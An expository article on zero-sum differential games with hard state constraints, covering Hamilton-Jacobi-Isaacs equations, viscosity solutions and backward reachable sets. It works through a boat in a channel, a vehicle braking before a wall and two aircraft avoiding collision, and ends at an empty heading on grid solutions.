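# Backward reachable sets, feasible states and the value of a game with a hard state constraint

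## Dynamic games with a constraint that must never be broken

A differential game is a contest between two players who steer the same system in continuous time. A differential equation describes how the system responds to both. In some of these games, one player is under a hard state constraint, which means that player must keep the system inside an allowed region at every moment, while the opponent may try to force it out. Air traffic is a standard example. In *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005) treat two aircraft as having collided once they come within five miles of each other, the separation that American rules require. Engineers often treat wind or an uncertain parameter as the second player, because a plan that keeps the system in the allowed region against the worst opponent also does so against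 any milder one.

The state x is a list of numbers, such as positions and speeds, and it changes according to

x' = f(x, u, v).

At each moment, Player 1 chooses the control u from a fixed set and Player 2 chooses v from another. If f is regular enough (roughly, if it changes at most in proportion to changes in x), a starting state and a pair of control functions determine exactly one path. The game runs from a starting time t to a fixed final time T and then yields a payoff g(x(T)), which Player 1 wants small and Player 2 wants large. A payoff that accumulates during the game can be put in the same form by adding the running total to x as another coordinate. The allowed region C consists of the states with c(x) ≤ 0, and a violation is any moment when c(x) > 0.

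Leave the constraint aside for a moment and take a boat in a straight channel, with x' = u + v. The engine, Player 1's control, gives any speed u between −2 and 2, and the current, Player 2's control, adds any v between −1 and 1. Let the payoff be |x(T)|, the final distance from a buoy at 0. Player 1 steers for the buoy at full power, the current pushes back, and the distance shrinks at a net speed of 1. The payoff under best play by both sides is the value of the game:

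U(t, x) = max(|x| − (T − t), 0).

### Who reacts to whom

"Best play" depends on what each player knows about the other. Mitchell and colleagues compare four possibilities. If both players fix their whole control in advance, neither can respond to anything, whereas a pilot or autopilot can. If one player knows the other's entire future control, that player knows too much. Feedback, in which each player responds to the current state, is the natural choice. However, Bernhard (2015) explains in *Pursuit-Evasion Games and Zero-sum Two-person Differential Games* that many games need feedback rules that jump from one control to another, and the differential equation may then have no solution, or several.

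The usual solution is to use non-anticipative strategies. A strategy β for Player 2 maps each control function u(·) of Player 1 to a reply β[u]. It is non-anticipative if, whenever u₁ and u₂ agree up to time s, the replies β[u₁] and β[u₂] also agree up to time s. The reacting player therefore sees the opponent's present move but nothing later. Strategies α for Player 1 are defined in the same way.

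Seeing the present move is still an advantage, so there are two candidate values:

U⁻(t, x) = inf over α of sup over v(·) of g(x(T)), where Player 1 reacts;

U⁺(t, x) = sup over β of inf over u(·) of g(x(T)), where Player 2 reacts.

Inf and sup are a minimum and a maximum that players may be able to approach but not reach. The lower value U⁻ never exceeds the upper value U⁺, and the game has a value when the two are equal.

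The value of a game can depend on which player gets to react to the other's move. In an example that goes back to Berkovitz, x' = (u − v)², each control is either 0 or 1, and the payoff is x(T), which Player 1 wants to minimize and Player 2 wants to maximize. The state stays put when the controls match and increases at rate 1 when they differ. Suppose the game starts from state x at time t. If Player 1 reacts, Player 1 matches every move and the payoff is x. If Player 2 reacts, Player 2 always picks the other number and the payoff is x + (T − t). Now add the constraint x ≤ 1 and start at 0 with 1.2 units of time left. Player 1 can keep the state at 0 by reacting, but if Player 2 reacts, the state crosses 1 after one unit of time and breaks the constraint.

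Isaacs's condition rules such cases out. It requires, for every state x and every vector p,

min over u of max over v of p · f(x, u, v) = max over v of min over u of p · f(x, u, v).

The expression p · f is the Hamiltonian of a game with only a terminal payoff. When p is the gradient of the value, p · f is the rate at which the state's motion changes the value. In Berkovitz's game with p = 1, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0. For the boat, p · f is pu + pv, so neither player's best choice depends on the other's, and both sides equal −|p|. In pursuit games where each player drives a separate vehicle, p · f is also a sum of one term for each player, and Bernhard notes that these games satisfy the condition automatically.

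When the condition fails, randomising can restore a value. In *Value Function of Differential Games without Isaacs Conditions*, Buckdahn, Li and Quincampoix (2012) divided the time interval into short pieces and proved that the lower and upper values in mixed strategies converge to a common limit as the pieces shrink. In Berkovitz's game both players toss fair coins, their controls differ half the time, and the value is x + (T − t)/2. Randomising helps less when the constraint is hard. Starting from 0 with 1.2 units of time left, the average path ends at 0.6, well short of the line at 1, but for any finite number of tosses there is some chance that nearly all of them favour Player 2 and the path reaches the line.

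Safety analysts often choose which player gets the advantage. Mitchell and colleagues give it to Player 2 because they would rather overestimate the set of dangerous states than underestimate it. They concede that this can be too pessimistic when v stands for an unknown constant, since Player 2 may then vary v over time. In *Reach-Avoid Differential Games Based on Invariant Generation*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2018) consider both orders of move for games with no final time. They define a lower and an upper safe set and show that the two coincide under Isaacs's condition.

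### The Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation

The value satisfies a partial differential equation, which one small time step is enough to suggest. Suppose Player 1 holds a control u for a short time h and Player 2, having seen it, holds v. The state moves to about x + h f(x, u, v), and best play from there is worth U at the new time and place. Hence

U(t, x) ≈ min over u of max over v of U(t + h, x + h f(x, u, v)).

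If U has a gradient ∇U, the right-hand side is, up to terms much smaller than h,

U(t, x) + h ∂U/∂t + h · min over u of max over v of ∇U · f(x, u, v).

Cancel U(t, x), divide by h and let h go to zero:

∂U/∂t + min over u of max over v of ∇U · f(x, u, v) = 0, with U(T, x) = g(x).

This is the unconstrained Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation. It is solved backwards from the final time, where the solution is known. If Player 2 committed first, the max would be outside the min. Isaacs's condition makes the two equations the same.

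For the boat, the equation becomes ∂U/∂t = |∂U/∂x|. The value found above satisfies it almost everywhere, since both sides are 1 far from the buoy and 0 near it. Where the two pieces meet, at |x| = T − t, the graph of U has a kink and no gradient exists. Requiring the equation to hold only away from kinks lets in false solutions. For example, Z(t, x) = |x| − (T − t) satisfies the equation everywhere except at x = 0 and has the right final values, but it is negative at the buoy before time T, and the boat's final distance from the buoy cannot be negative.

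A viscosity solution is a continuous function that passes a test at every point, including its kinks. If a smooth function φ touches the candidate at a point and lies below it nearby, putting the derivatives of φ into the left-hand side of the equation must give zero or less, because best play over a short step cannot raise φ above the value it started from. If φ touches from above, the result must be zero or more. The true value passes this test everywhere, but Z fails it at the buoy. The function φ = −(T − t), which is flat in x, touches Z there from below, and its derivatives give 1 − 0 = 1, which is greater than zero.

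Crandall and Lions introduced viscosity solutions in 1983. Bardi (2016), in *PDEs for differential games*, credits Evans and Souganidis (1984) with connecting them to values in non-anticipative strategies. In Bernhard's statement of the theorem, the game has a value under Isaacs's condition and suitable regularity. That value is the only bounded, uniformly continuous viscosity solution of the equation, and all the other definitions of value agree with it.

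### A hard constraint and a large penalty

To add the constraint, suppose a weir crosses the channel at x = 0, so that c(x) = x and the boat must stay at or below 0. The payoff is now −x(T), so Player 1 wants to finish as far up the channel as possible. Replacing the constraint with a penalty would let us keep using the unconstrained theory, but the boat could still cross the weir. Let the penalty be k times the square of the farthest distance past the weir. The engine is stronger than the current, so with enough time Player 1 can hold the boat at practically any position. The best position minimises −x + kx², which gives x = 1/(2k), past the weir. With k = 50 the boat overshoots by 0.01. A larger k reduces the overshoot, but no finite k removes it.

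A fixed penalty for any violation, however slight, works better. If all payoffs lie between m and M, a penalty above M − m makes every violation worse for Player 1 than any safe outcome, so Player 1 will avoid violations wherever possible. But choosing the penalty requires knowing m and M, and the value now jumps at the boundary of the set of states from which a violation is avoidable. Under a hard constraint, no gain in payoff compensates for a violation of any size. One way to encode this, used for a football attacker who must not be caught, is to make the payoff infinite once a violation has happened. Bernhard uses a similar method in pursuit games, where the minimising player wants capture above all else and the payoff is infinite if capture never happens.

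### Isaacs's two kinds of question

With a hard constraint, we ask whether Player 1 can stay safe and, if so, how well Player 1 can do while staying safe. This distinction dates back to the start of differential game theory. Rufus Isaacs joined the RAND Corporation in 1948 and wrote his first paper on the subject, *Games of pursuit*, in November 1951. According to *Rufus Philip Isaacs and the Early Years of Differential Games*, he published the theory only in internal RAND papers until 1965. In his book of that year, he separated games of kind, which have a yes-or-no outcome such as capture or escape, from games of degree, which have a numerical payoff. He also remarked in the preface, reproduced in MacTutor's *Reviews of Isaacs' Differential Games*, that the control engineer's question of which states a system can reach is essentially a special case of a game of kind.

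In a pursuit game, the game of kind divides the starting states into those from which the Pursuer can force capture and those from which the Evader can guarantee escape. If capture represents violating the constraint, the Evader is Player 1, the capturable states are the infeasible set, and the safe states are the feasible set. Isaacs called the surface between the two sets a barrier. At a smooth point of the barrier with normal vector ν, the min-max of ν · f is zero, so neither player can force the state across if the other plays correctly. Ruling out a third set of states, from which neither player can guarantee an outcome, requires a theorem. Bernhard reports proofs for essentially all pursuit games of interest, under Isaacs's condition. Berkovitz's game shows why the condition is needed, because from 0 with 1.2 units left, whichever player reacts to the other gets the outcome they want.

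With a hard constraint, the game of degree takes place among the states where Player 1 is safe, whereas Isaacs placed it inside the capture zone, usually with the time until capture as the payoff.

The two questions are closely related. Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues (2026), in *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, list "stay inside the constraint until the final time" and "stay inside it and also finish in a given terminal set" as separate tasks. For each task, the sign of a value function gives the yes-or-no answer. If the terminal set consists of the states with payoff below some number k, the second task asks whether Player 1 can stay inside the constraint and finish with a payoff below k. Answering this for every k gives the best payoff Player 1 can guarantee. Bernhard also mentions converting a game of degree into a family of games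 of kind in this way, and warns that it takes care.

We must find and remove the infeasible states before computing the value on the rest. Removing only the states that already break the constraint is not enough, because the current can force a violation from some states that still satisfy it. Suppose the current in the channel can reach speed 3, the engine can reach speed 2, and the boat starts half a unit below the weir with one unit of time left. The boat is inside the allowed region C, but the current can still carry it over the weir. The feasible set Q(t) is x ≤ −(T − t), which is smaller than C until the final time. The unconstrained value at this state is 1.5, which does not reveal the danger, because a current chosen only to maximize the payoff −x(T) pushes the boat away from the weir.

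The constrained value does not always equal the unconstrained value, even on feasible states. In the earlier example with the weaker current, every allowed state is feasible. From the same starting point, the unconstrained value is −0.5, since the boat would finish half a unit beyond the weir. The constrained value V is 0, because the best Player 1 can do is bring the boat up to the weir and hold it there. V jumps to infinity across the weir. Jumps can also occur inside the feasible set, and Xue and colleagues point out that a discontinuous viscosity solution may no longer be unique, so solving the equation may not determine the value.

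## A vehicle braking before a wall: finding the infeasible states by hand

A vehicle is s metres from a wall and approaches it at v metres per second. It can also reverse, in which case v is negative. Player 1 drives and controls the acceleration u, up to 6 m/s² towards the wall or away from it. Player 2 is a disturbance d of up to 1 m/s² either way, such as a gust or a slope. The state is the pair (s, v), and it changes according to

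s' = −v, v' = u + d.

Engineers call this system a double integrator, because integrating the acceleration once gives the speed and integrating it again gives the position. MERL's *Reachability using Polytope/ConstrainedZonotope classes* uses the same equations for a robot that moves along a line. The constraint is s ≥ 0, so c = −s, and Player 1 may touch the wall but not pass it. The equations don't include the wall, so a path that breaks the constraint continues to negative s.

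Let h = T − t be the number of seconds left. The infeasible states are those from which Player 2 can force s below 0 within that time.

### The stopping distance

Suppose Player 2 pushes the vehicle towards the wall with d = 1 the whole time. However hard Player 1 brakes, the speed drops by at most 5 m/s every second, so after τ seconds the distance to the wall is at most

s − vτ + 2.5τ².

If this is negative for some τ up to h, Player 2 has forced a violation. Now suppose Player 1 brakes fully, with u = −6, the whole time. Whatever Player 2 does, the speed drops by at least 5 m/s every second, and the distance is at least s − vτ + 2.5τ². If that expression never becomes negative, Player 1 is safe. The two arguments together cover every state, so from each state one of the players can guarantee the outcome. Both players use constant controls, so neither gains here by seeing the other's move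 first, unlike in Berkovitz's game.

It remains to find the lowest value of the expression. For v above 0 it falls until τ = v/5, when the vehicle comes to rest, and then rises. If the vehicle has time to stop, the lowest value is s − v²/10. If it does not, the lowest value comes at the end, when τ = h. The infeasible states with v above 0 are therefore

s < v²/10 if v/5 ≤ h,

s < vh − 2.5h² if v/5 > h.

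When v is zero or negative, only the states already beyond the wall are infeasible.

At 20 m/s, Player 1 needs 40 m on a long horizon, and 30 m if only 2 seconds remain. Without the disturbance, the vehicle would brake at the full 6 m/s² and the long-horizon distance would be 20²/12, or 33.3 m. A disturbance one sixth as strong as the brakes lengthens the stopping distance by a fifth.

A textbook example confirms the parabola. In *The region of inevitable collision*, Steven LaValle takes a double integrator with a control between −1 and 1 and no disturbance, and finds a stopping distance of v²/2. With a net deceleration of 5 instead of 1, this becomes v²/10. LaValle begins with a robot travelling at 100 km/h, two metres from a wall; at that speed, the vehicle here would need 77 m to stop. Isaacs's condition for a barrier also confirms the curve. The normal vector to s = v²/10 is (1, −v/5),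 and its dot product with (−v, u + d) is −v − (v/5)(u + d). This is zero when u + d = −5, which happens when Player 1 brakes fully and Player 2 pushes fully the other way.

LaValle's word "inevitable" suits a system without a disturbance but is too strong here. From 30 m at 20 m/s, Player 2 can force the vehicle through the wall. If the disturbance helped the brakes instead, the deceleration would be 7 m/s² and the vehicle would stop within 28.6 m.

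### How the set grows, and where it stops

A longer horizon helps Player 2, but each added second helps less. At 20 m/s, the first second moves the edge of the infeasible set out to 17.5 m. The next three seconds add 12.5 m, 7.5 m and 2.5 m, which brings the edge to 40 m. The edge doesn't move after four seconds, because the vehicle has stopped and Player 1 can reverse.

On a graph of distance against speed, the edge of the set follows the parabola s = v²/10 up to the speed 5h, then continues along the tangent at that point, the line s = vh − 2.5h². At any given speed v, the set stops growing once h reaches v/5 seconds. The set as a whole stops growing only if the vehicle has a top speed.

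The limit is the set of states with v > 0 and s < v²/10. The remaining allowed states form the largest subset of the constraint set in which Player 1 can keep the system forever. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) call this subset the maximal control-invariant set in *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control*. The dissertation *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) also uses a braking double integrator to illustrate how this set differs from the constraint set.

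Choi, Lee and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* that more states count as safe when the horizon is finite. For example, a vehicle 35 m from the wall at 20 m/s with 2 seconds left is feasible, because under full braking against the worst disturbance it travels only 30 m in that time. But it ends the game 5 m from the wall at 10 m/s and needs 10 m to stop, so it would hit the wall about 0.6 seconds later.

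Whether that matters depends on what happens at time T. Choi and colleagues consider tasks that end, such as a walking robot that must stay safe only until it reaches its goal. In one of their simulations, a car that had to stay safe for a fixed time reached its goal, while a car that had to be able to stay safe forever could not. Wang and colleagues worry about a controller that plans a short way ahead, acts, and then plans again. Each plan can be safe up to its own horizon and still lead to a violation later. They therefore require every plan to end inside the control-invariant set. For the braking vehicle, this would mean ending with s ≥ v²/10 whenever v is positive, and the state at 35 m would become infeasible.

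### Finishing close to the wall

So far the game has had only a yes-or-no outcome. Now let the payoff be 1 + |s(T)|, so that Player 1 wants to finish as close to the wall as possible without ever passing it. The final speed does not affect the payoff. The 1 keeps the payoff above zero, which will matter in the football game, where we multiply the payoff by a factor that can be infinite.

On the feasible set the constrained value is

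V = 1 + max(0, s − vh − 2.5h²),

and elsewhere it is infinite. The second part is immediate, since from an infeasible state Player 2 can force a violation. The first part takes a bound from each player.

Player 2 can hold the vehicle back with d = −1. The vehicle's speed towards the wall then rises by at most 5 m/s per second, so it covers at most vh + 2.5h² metres. If the wall is farther away than that, the remaining gap is at least s − vh − 2.5h², and Player 1 cannot achieve a better value than the formula gives.

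To show that Player 1 can do as well as the formula, let Player 1 react to the current disturbance and choose u = w − d. This cancels the disturbance, and Player 1 can produce any net acceleration w between −5 and 5 without exceeding the limit of 6. Player 1 then brakes with w = −5 for σ seconds and accelerates with w = 5 for the remaining h − σ. Adding up the two stretches gives the final distance:

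s(T) = s − vh − 2.5h² + 5σ(2h − σ).

If s − vh − 2.5h² is at least zero, Player 1 achieves the bound by setting σ = 0 and accelerating throughout. This path is safe because the graph of distance against time bends downwards under constant acceleration towards the wall. The distance therefore never falls below the smaller of its initial and final values, both of which are at least zero.

If s − vh − 2.5h² is negative, accelerating throughout would carry the vehicle past the wall, while braking throughout would leave it at distance s − vh + 2.5h². This second distance is never negative from a feasible state, because full braking keeps the vehicle on the allowed side until the end. If the vehicle brakes for a time σ and then accelerates, its final distance increases continuously with σ, so some σ between 0 and h makes that distance exactly zero. The braking stretch is safe because the starting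 state is feasible. The accelerating stretch is safe because the distance starts at or above zero, ends at zero, and its graph against time bends downwards. The payoff is therefore 1, the lowest possible, which completes the proof.

For example, suppose the vehicle is 60 m from the wall, moving at 20 m/s, with 4 seconds left. Player 1 brakes for 2 seconds, which brings the vehicle to 30 m and 10 m/s, then accelerates for 2 seconds and reaches the wall exactly at time T, moving at 20 m/s. The final speed doesn't matter because the game ends at T and the payoff depends only on position. If the vehicle started 150 m from the wall instead, it could cover at most 120 m, and V would be 31.

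If Player 2 reacts instead, Player 1 cannot cancel the disturbance exactly. Player 1 can still measure the state at short intervals, accelerate only when even the worst disturbance would leave the next state feasible, and brake otherwise. By shortening the intervals, Player 1 can get arbitrarily close to the same payoff.

Applying full power in one direction and then the other, with a single switch, is also the classical way to bring a double integrator to rest at a given point as fast as possible. *Analytic Solution of the Time-Optimal Control of a Double Integrator* (2019) gives the curve on which the switch occurs. For a vehicle with unit acceleration approaching the point, this curve is again LaValle's parabola, because the fastest way to come to rest at the wall is to brake at the last moment when stopping is still possible.

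### Why the endpoint is not enough

The vehicle now starts 30 m from the wall, moving toward it at 20 m/s, with 8 seconds left. This starting state satisfies the constraint. Player 1 brakes fully and Player 2 pushes the other way. After 2 seconds the vehicle passes the wall at 10 m/s, and after 4 seconds it stops 10 m beyond it. It then reverses, passes the wall again after 6 seconds, and ends the game back at 30 m.

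The start and end states are both allowed, so checking only those two would not show that the start is infeasible. The unconstrained value U doesn't show this either. If Player 1 brakes for about 5.55 seconds and accelerates for the rest of the time, the vehicle finishes exactly at the wall, so U = 1, the best possible payoff. But V is infinite, because the vehicle needs 40 m to stop and has only 30 m.

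In this game, U and V are equal on the feasible set, because from any feasible state Player 1 can achieve the lowest unconstrained payoff on a path that respects the wall. Unlike the weir in the boat's channel, the wall therefore does not raise Player 1's payoff on the feasible set. Its only effect is to make some states infeasible.

Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, distinguish the backward reachable set from the backward reachable tube. Both are defined relative to a target, which here is the forbidden region s < 0. The set contains the states from which Player 2 can force the system into the target at exactly the final time. The tube contains those from which Player 2 can do so at some moment up to the final time. A hard constraint must hold at every moment, so the tube is the one needed here. Usage varies, however. Mitchell (2004), in *Demonstrating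 Numerical Convergence to the Analytic Solution of some Backwards Reachable Sets*, uses "set" for the states that lead to the target within the time available, which is the tube.

For a vehicle at 20 m/s, the two tests give the following threshold distances from the wall, in metres. Player 2 can force the violation from any distance below the threshold.

| Seconds left | Violation at any moment (tube) | Violation at the final moment (set) |
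|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| 2 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | 40 | 40 |
| 6 | 40 | 30 |
| 8 | 40 | 0 |
| 10 | 40 | −50 |

The tests give the same result as long as the vehicle has no time to cross the wall and come back. Beyond that, the endpoint test passes more states with each additional second, and with 8 seconds left it passes every allowed state at this speed. With 10 seconds left, it even passes a vehicle that starts 50 m past the wall.

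One repair is to apply the endpoint test at every moment up to T and reject any state that fails at least once. This works for the braking vehicle because full braking is the best defence at every moment. Mitchell shows in *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis* that it does not work in general. The endpoint test fixes the moment before Player 1 chooses a control, so Player 1 may need a different control to escape at each moment. Suppose one barrier closes the left lane of a two-lane road and another closes the right lane just beyond it, too soon for a car to change lanes. The car could be in the open lane at either barrier, but no single path avoids both.

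The usual solution is to score each path by its worst moment. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (Paudel and Borquez, 2026) uses the smallest value along the path of a function that is positive outside the forbidden region, so a path that enters the region keeps its bad score even if it leaves again. For the vehicle, that function can be s. The path from 30 m scores −10 because it goes 10 m past the wall, and no control gives Player 1 a better score against the worst disturbance.

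### When the disturbance does more than weaken the brakes

This game was easy to solve by hand because Player 2's input enters the dynamics in the same place as Player 1's. The Hamiltonian contains u and d only through p₂u + p₂d, where p = (p₁, p₂) is the gradient of a value function. Player 1 makes the first term −6|p₂| and Player 2 makes the second |p₂|, so their sum is −5|p₂| for every p. A single driver with no opponent and brakes of 5 m/s² gives the same expression, so the opponent's only effect on the answer is to reduce the braking from 6 to 5 m/s².

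A large enough disturbance can cancel a vehicle's braking. Trakas, Bechlioulis and Berger (2026), in *Safe Platooning under Input Constraints with Link-Wise Velocity String Stability*, subtract the steepest slope and the largest disturbance from the braking power of cars driving in a line. They leave out the helpful effect of rolling friction because it fades as the car comes to a stop. If the slope and disturbance together can match the brakes, the cars have no guaranteed finite stopping distance. In the braking game, a disturbance of up to 6 m/s² would have this effect. The infeasible set would then be s < vh for every positive v, and it would keep growing for as long as the game lasted.

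Moving the disturbance to a different equation changes the shape of the set as well as its size. Choi and colleagues use a double integrator in which Player 2 disturbs the position directly, by up to 0.2 m/s, while Player 1 controls an acceleration of up to 0.5 m/s². If this vehicle is heading for a wall, in the worst case it approaches at v + 0.2 and stops getting closer only once v has fallen to −0.2. On a long horizon it needs (v + 0.2)² metres, compared with v² if nothing disturbs it. The disturbance shifts the parabola along the velocity axis, which weaker brakes could not do. At v = 0, a vehicle with weak brakes is safe at any distance from the wall, but this one is infeasible at 3 cm because the disturbance can carry it into the wall before it starts moving away.

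The obstacle may also be a moving car. Trakas and colleagues replace v² in the stopping distance with the difference between the squares of the two cars' speeds. If the car in front is doing 10 m/s and the one behind 20 m/s, with 5 m/s² of braking, this term is 30 m instead of 40 m. If the rear car cannot measure the other's speed, they set that speed to zero, which is the cautious choice and gives the same formula as for the wall.

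In the game, Player 1 also knows s and v exactly. A driver who reads 20 m/s when the true speed is 21 needs 44.1 m to stop instead of 40, and may be in the infeasible set without knowing it. Paudel and Borquez warn against applying a safe set to an estimate as if it were the true state. They argue that a fixed extra margin does not solve this, because it wastes space where the estimate is good and the error changes as new measurements arrive. They add the uncertainty to the state and compute the infeasible set over both.

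Player 1 may be able to start safely at a higher speed after learning about the disturbance. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (2026) considers a vehicle approaching a wall with brakes of fixed but unknown strength. The controller chooses the starting speed, and higher speeds are better. Each safe stop provides a noisy measurement of the deceleration, so the controller can repeat the run with a better estimate. If the disturbance in the braking game were an unknown constant, only speeds up to 20 m/s would be safe from 40 m for every possible constant. A driver who had learned that the brakes deliver 7 m/s² could start at 23.7 m/s. The game rules this out because an opponent chooses the disturbance and may vary it.

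On a line, Player 1 can only brake. In the plane, a vehicle may also be able to swerve, and the best direction depends on where it is. In one of Mitchell's examples, a point moves right at speed 1 and can also move up or down at up to speed 1. In front of a block 4 units high, the doomed states form a triangle whose tip is 2 units ahead of the middle of the block. The point should go up if it is above the centre line and down if it is below, and the tip is where these two responses meet. If an opponent could steer too, it could respond with a swerve of its own, and subtracting its strength from Player 1's would no longer give the doomed states.

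## Two aircraft on a possible collision course: computing the backward reachable set

When both vehicles can steer, finding the infeasible set takes either a long geometric construction or a computer. The standard test case is the collision game of Mitchell and colleagues. Two aircraft fly at the same height and the same constant speed, and each pilot controls only the rate of turn. Player 1 flies the evader and tries to keep the aircraft apart, while Player 2 flies the pursuer and tries to bring them within the collision radius. The game includes a pursuer to cover the worst case, although real pilots don't try to collide.

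Two positions and two headings make six numbers. Only the relative position matters, so three numbers are enough. Put the evader at the origin, facing along the positive x₁ axis. Then (x₁, x₂) is the pursuer's position and x₃ is its heading relative to the evader's. In Mitchell's tests of 2004 both speeds are 5, the turn rates u and v lie between −1 and 1, and the collision radius is 5:

x₁' = −5 + 5 cos x₃ + u x₂

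x₂' = 5 sin x₃ − u x₁

x₃' = v − u

The evader's control u appears in the first two equations because the coordinates turn with the evader. An aircraft in its tightest turn flies a circle of radius 5. If the unit of length is a nautical mile and the aircraft fly at 450 knots, one unit of time is 40 seconds.

### Stopping the motion at the moment of collision

Let b(x) be the distance between the aircraft minus 5. The forbidden region is where b is at most 0, so a distance of exactly 5 counts as a collision. This makes b the constraint function c with its sign reversed, and Player 1 wants b to be large. A state belongs to the backward reachable set at time t if Player 2 has a non-anticipative strategy that brings b to 0 or below at some moment between t and T, whatever control Player 1 uses.

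In stricter vocabulary this "set" is a tube, because a collision at any moment counts. Mitchell later adopted that word himself in *A Robust Controlled Backward Reach Tube with (Almost) Analytic Solution* (2020). He complains there that "reachability" had come to cover problems with no control, one control or two opposed controls, and proposes the name "robust controlled backward reach tube" for the last kind.

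A payoff that depends only on the final state gives the wrong set, as it did for the braking vehicle. Suppose the aircraft are 7 apart and facing each other, with 1.5 units of time left. If Player 2 flies straight, they are within 4.6 of each other after 0.25 units of time, whatever Player 1 does. But if Player 1 flies straight, the aircraft pass through each other in the model and end at least 5.4 apart, however Player 2 turns. A game scored only at time T would therefore wrongly classify the starting state as safe.

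The 2005 solution gives Player 2 an extra control, a number w between 0 and 1 that multiplies the motion:

x' = w f(x, u, v).

With w = 1 the aircraft move normally, and with w = 0 they stop where they are while time continues. The payoff is still b at time T. If Player 2 can force a collision in the original game, Player 2 can force the same collision here and set w = 0 when it happens, so the aircraft are still in collision at time T. Player 2 doesn't need to know the future to do this. The new control also doesn't create collisions that were impossible before, because a slowed path visits the same states in the same order, though it may stop early.

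Mitchell reports that André Platzer found a circular step in the published proof of that second half of the argument. The version in Mitchell's 2002 dissertation avoids this by proving a slightly weaker claim with a strict inequality. The difference should matter only for states exactly on the edge of the set.

The extra control changes the Hamiltonian in a simple way. Let

H(x, p) = max over u of min over v of p · f(x, u, v).

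With w included, Player 2 also minimises w times this quantity. If H is negative, the best choice is w = 1, which leaves H. If H is positive, the best choice is w = 0, which gives 0. The new Hamiltonian is therefore min(0, H), and the value B(t, x) of the game is the viscosity solution of

∂B/∂t + min(0, H(x, ∇B)) = 0, with B(T, x) = b(x).

The backward reachable set at time t consists of the states with B(t, x) ≤ 0. For the two aircraft,

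H = −5p₁(1 − cos x₃) + 5p₂ sin x₃ + |p₁x₂ − p₂x₁ − p₃| − |p₃|.

The first small step back from time T, with the aircraft on opposite headings (x₃ = π), shows what the minimum does. At time T the gradient of b points straight away from the evader and has length 1. If the pursuer is directly ahead, H is −10, and the edge of the set moves outwards at 10, the speed at which the aircraft close. If the pursuer is directly behind, the aircraft are separating and H is +10. The minimum then keeps the edge where it is. Otherwise the edge would move inwards at 10, and states already in collision would begin to count as safe.

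Some of the same researchers had tried other solutions. One changed the Hamiltonian only inside the forbidden region, which could make the value discontinuous and was hard to compute accurately. Another took the minimum in a separate step afterwards, which was faster but could give wrong answers when the forbidden region or the Hamiltonian was not convex.

### A value that can never exceed the buffer

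B can also be described without freezing, as the smallest buffer along the path under best play. For any number k, Player 2 can stop the motion as soon as the buffer falls to k, so B is at most k when Player 2 can force the buffer down to k at some moment. From a state with B = 3, Player 1 can keep the aircraft at least 8 apart but can't guarantee a greater distance.

The smallest buffer along a path can't be larger than the buffer at its start, so B never exceeds b. Hirsch and colleagues build this cap into the equation:

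min{ b(x) − B, ∂B/∂t + H(x, ∇B) } = 0, with B(T, x) = b(x).

Both entries must be at least zero, and one of them must equal zero. This agrees with the freezing equation wherever B has a gradient. If B is below b, the second entry is zero, so ∂B/∂t = −H. Having more time left can only lower B, so ∂B/∂t is at least zero, H is at most zero, and min(0, H) is just H. If B equals b over some stretch of time, ∂B/∂t = 0, so H is at least zero and min(0, H) is zero.

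The two forms differ when the forbidden region moves, as when the aircraft must avoid a drifting storm. An aircraft frozen inside the storm may be in clear air at time T because the storm has moved on. The capped form can handle this with only a buffer that depends on time, and Hirsch and colleagues prove their results for both moving and fixed constraints.

### One reply that beats every control

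In the 2005 definition, a single reply strategy of Player 2 must beat every control of Player 1. The alternative definition requires that for every reply strategy of Player 1, Player 2 has some control that beats it. The 2005 condition is easier to meet, even though one strategy must work in every case, because that strategy can react to the control Player 1 uses.

In Berkovitz's game, with 1.2 units of time left and the limit at 1, the state 0 is infeasible under the 2005 definition, where Player 2 reacts, but feasible under the alternative, where Player 1 reacts. The upper and lower safe sets of Xue and colleagues also differ in which player reacts. Player 2 reacts in the upper set's definition, so despite its name, the upper set is never larger than the lower set.

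Mitchell explains that Player 2 has the advantage, even though Player 1 chooses last. Player 2 commits to a rule but still sees each of Player 1's moves before replying. Player 1 knows the rule and can therefore work out the current state at every moment, but only Player 2 sees the opponent's present move.

This is the cautious choice for a set that marks danger. Mitchell and colleagues note that the resulting set is never smaller than the one for players who, like real controllers, react only to the current state. In the collision game the choice makes no difference, because each player steers a separate vehicle and Isaacs's condition holds.

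### Isaacs's barrier, worked out for two aircraft

This game has an almost exact solution, which makes it useful for testing software. A. W. Merz solved it in 1972 as "the game of two identical cars", using Isaacs's method. Mitchell (2001), in *Games of Two Identical Vehicles*, filled in the algebra and adapted the solution to a frame centred on the evader.

The method follows optimal paths backwards from the edge of the collision disc. Both controls are constant on each stretch of a path. The aircraft turn in opposite directions, turn in the same direction, or the evader turns while the pursuer flies straight. The starting points of these paths form the barrier. At any fixed relative heading, the edge of the infeasible set consists of half the collision circle and two smooth curves that start at the ends of that half-circle and meet at a sharp point. The evader turns in opposite directions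 from the two curves, and both turns are equally good at the point where the curves meet.

When the aircraft fly straight at each other, symmetry reduces the equations for the sharp point to one:

1 − π + 2τ = −2 cot τ.

The solution for the length of the encounter is τ ≈ 2.55, and the distance at the start is 10/sin τ, or about 17.8. The evader turns right as hard as possible the whole time. The pursuer turns left, towards the same side, for 0.60 units of time and then flies straight for 1.95. At the end the pursuer is directly behind the evader, on the same heading and exactly 5 away. If they had started slightly closer, they would have collided. At 450 knots the evader would have to start turning about 18 miles from the oncoming aircraft, and the encounter would last about 100 seconds.

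Once the headings are equal, the evader can keep the pursuer from getting closer by copying its turns. With u = v, the relative position only rotates and the distance stays the same. So for aircraft on the same heading, the infeasible set is just the collision disc. This result, like the whole construction, depends on the aircraft being identical. A slightly faster pursuer would close the gap from behind.

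The barrier is exact except at the sharp points, which require solving a pair of trigonometric equations numerically. But it is only a surface separating capture from escape, and it does not give the closest approach for a state on either side. Mitchell also sees no obvious way to extend it to aircraft that can change speed.

### Solving the equation on a grid

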